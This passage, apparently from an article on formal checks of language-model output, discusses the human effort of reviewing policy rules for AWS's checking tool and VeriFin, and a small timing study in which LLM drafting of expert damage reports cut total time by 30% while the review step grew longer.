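Human work is the larger burden. Somebody has to review each policy, and Bayless and colleagues acknowledge that a document of several hundred pages can produce more rules than people can comfortably check. The test generator that AWS added in November 2025 saves some effort by writing sample questions and answers, but a person who knows the policy still has to decide what the right result is. In the interview with Werner, Cook says that two of the field's biggest challenges are formalizing rules without specialist knowledge and getting groups of people to agree on what their own rules mean. VeriFin needs no review of each document, but building it first required compiling 59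 financial measures and 126 concepts.

Sigloch and Benzmüller timed the whole job, which is unusual. Their expert wrote three damage reports with the software and three comparable ones without it. With the software, writing took half as long and research took a third less time, but the final review took twice as long. Total time fell by 30%. This is only a rough indication, since it comes from one expert and six reports. The time saving came from having a language model draft the text. The checks didn't shorten the expert's review, which the system still requires before any report goes to a court or an insurer.
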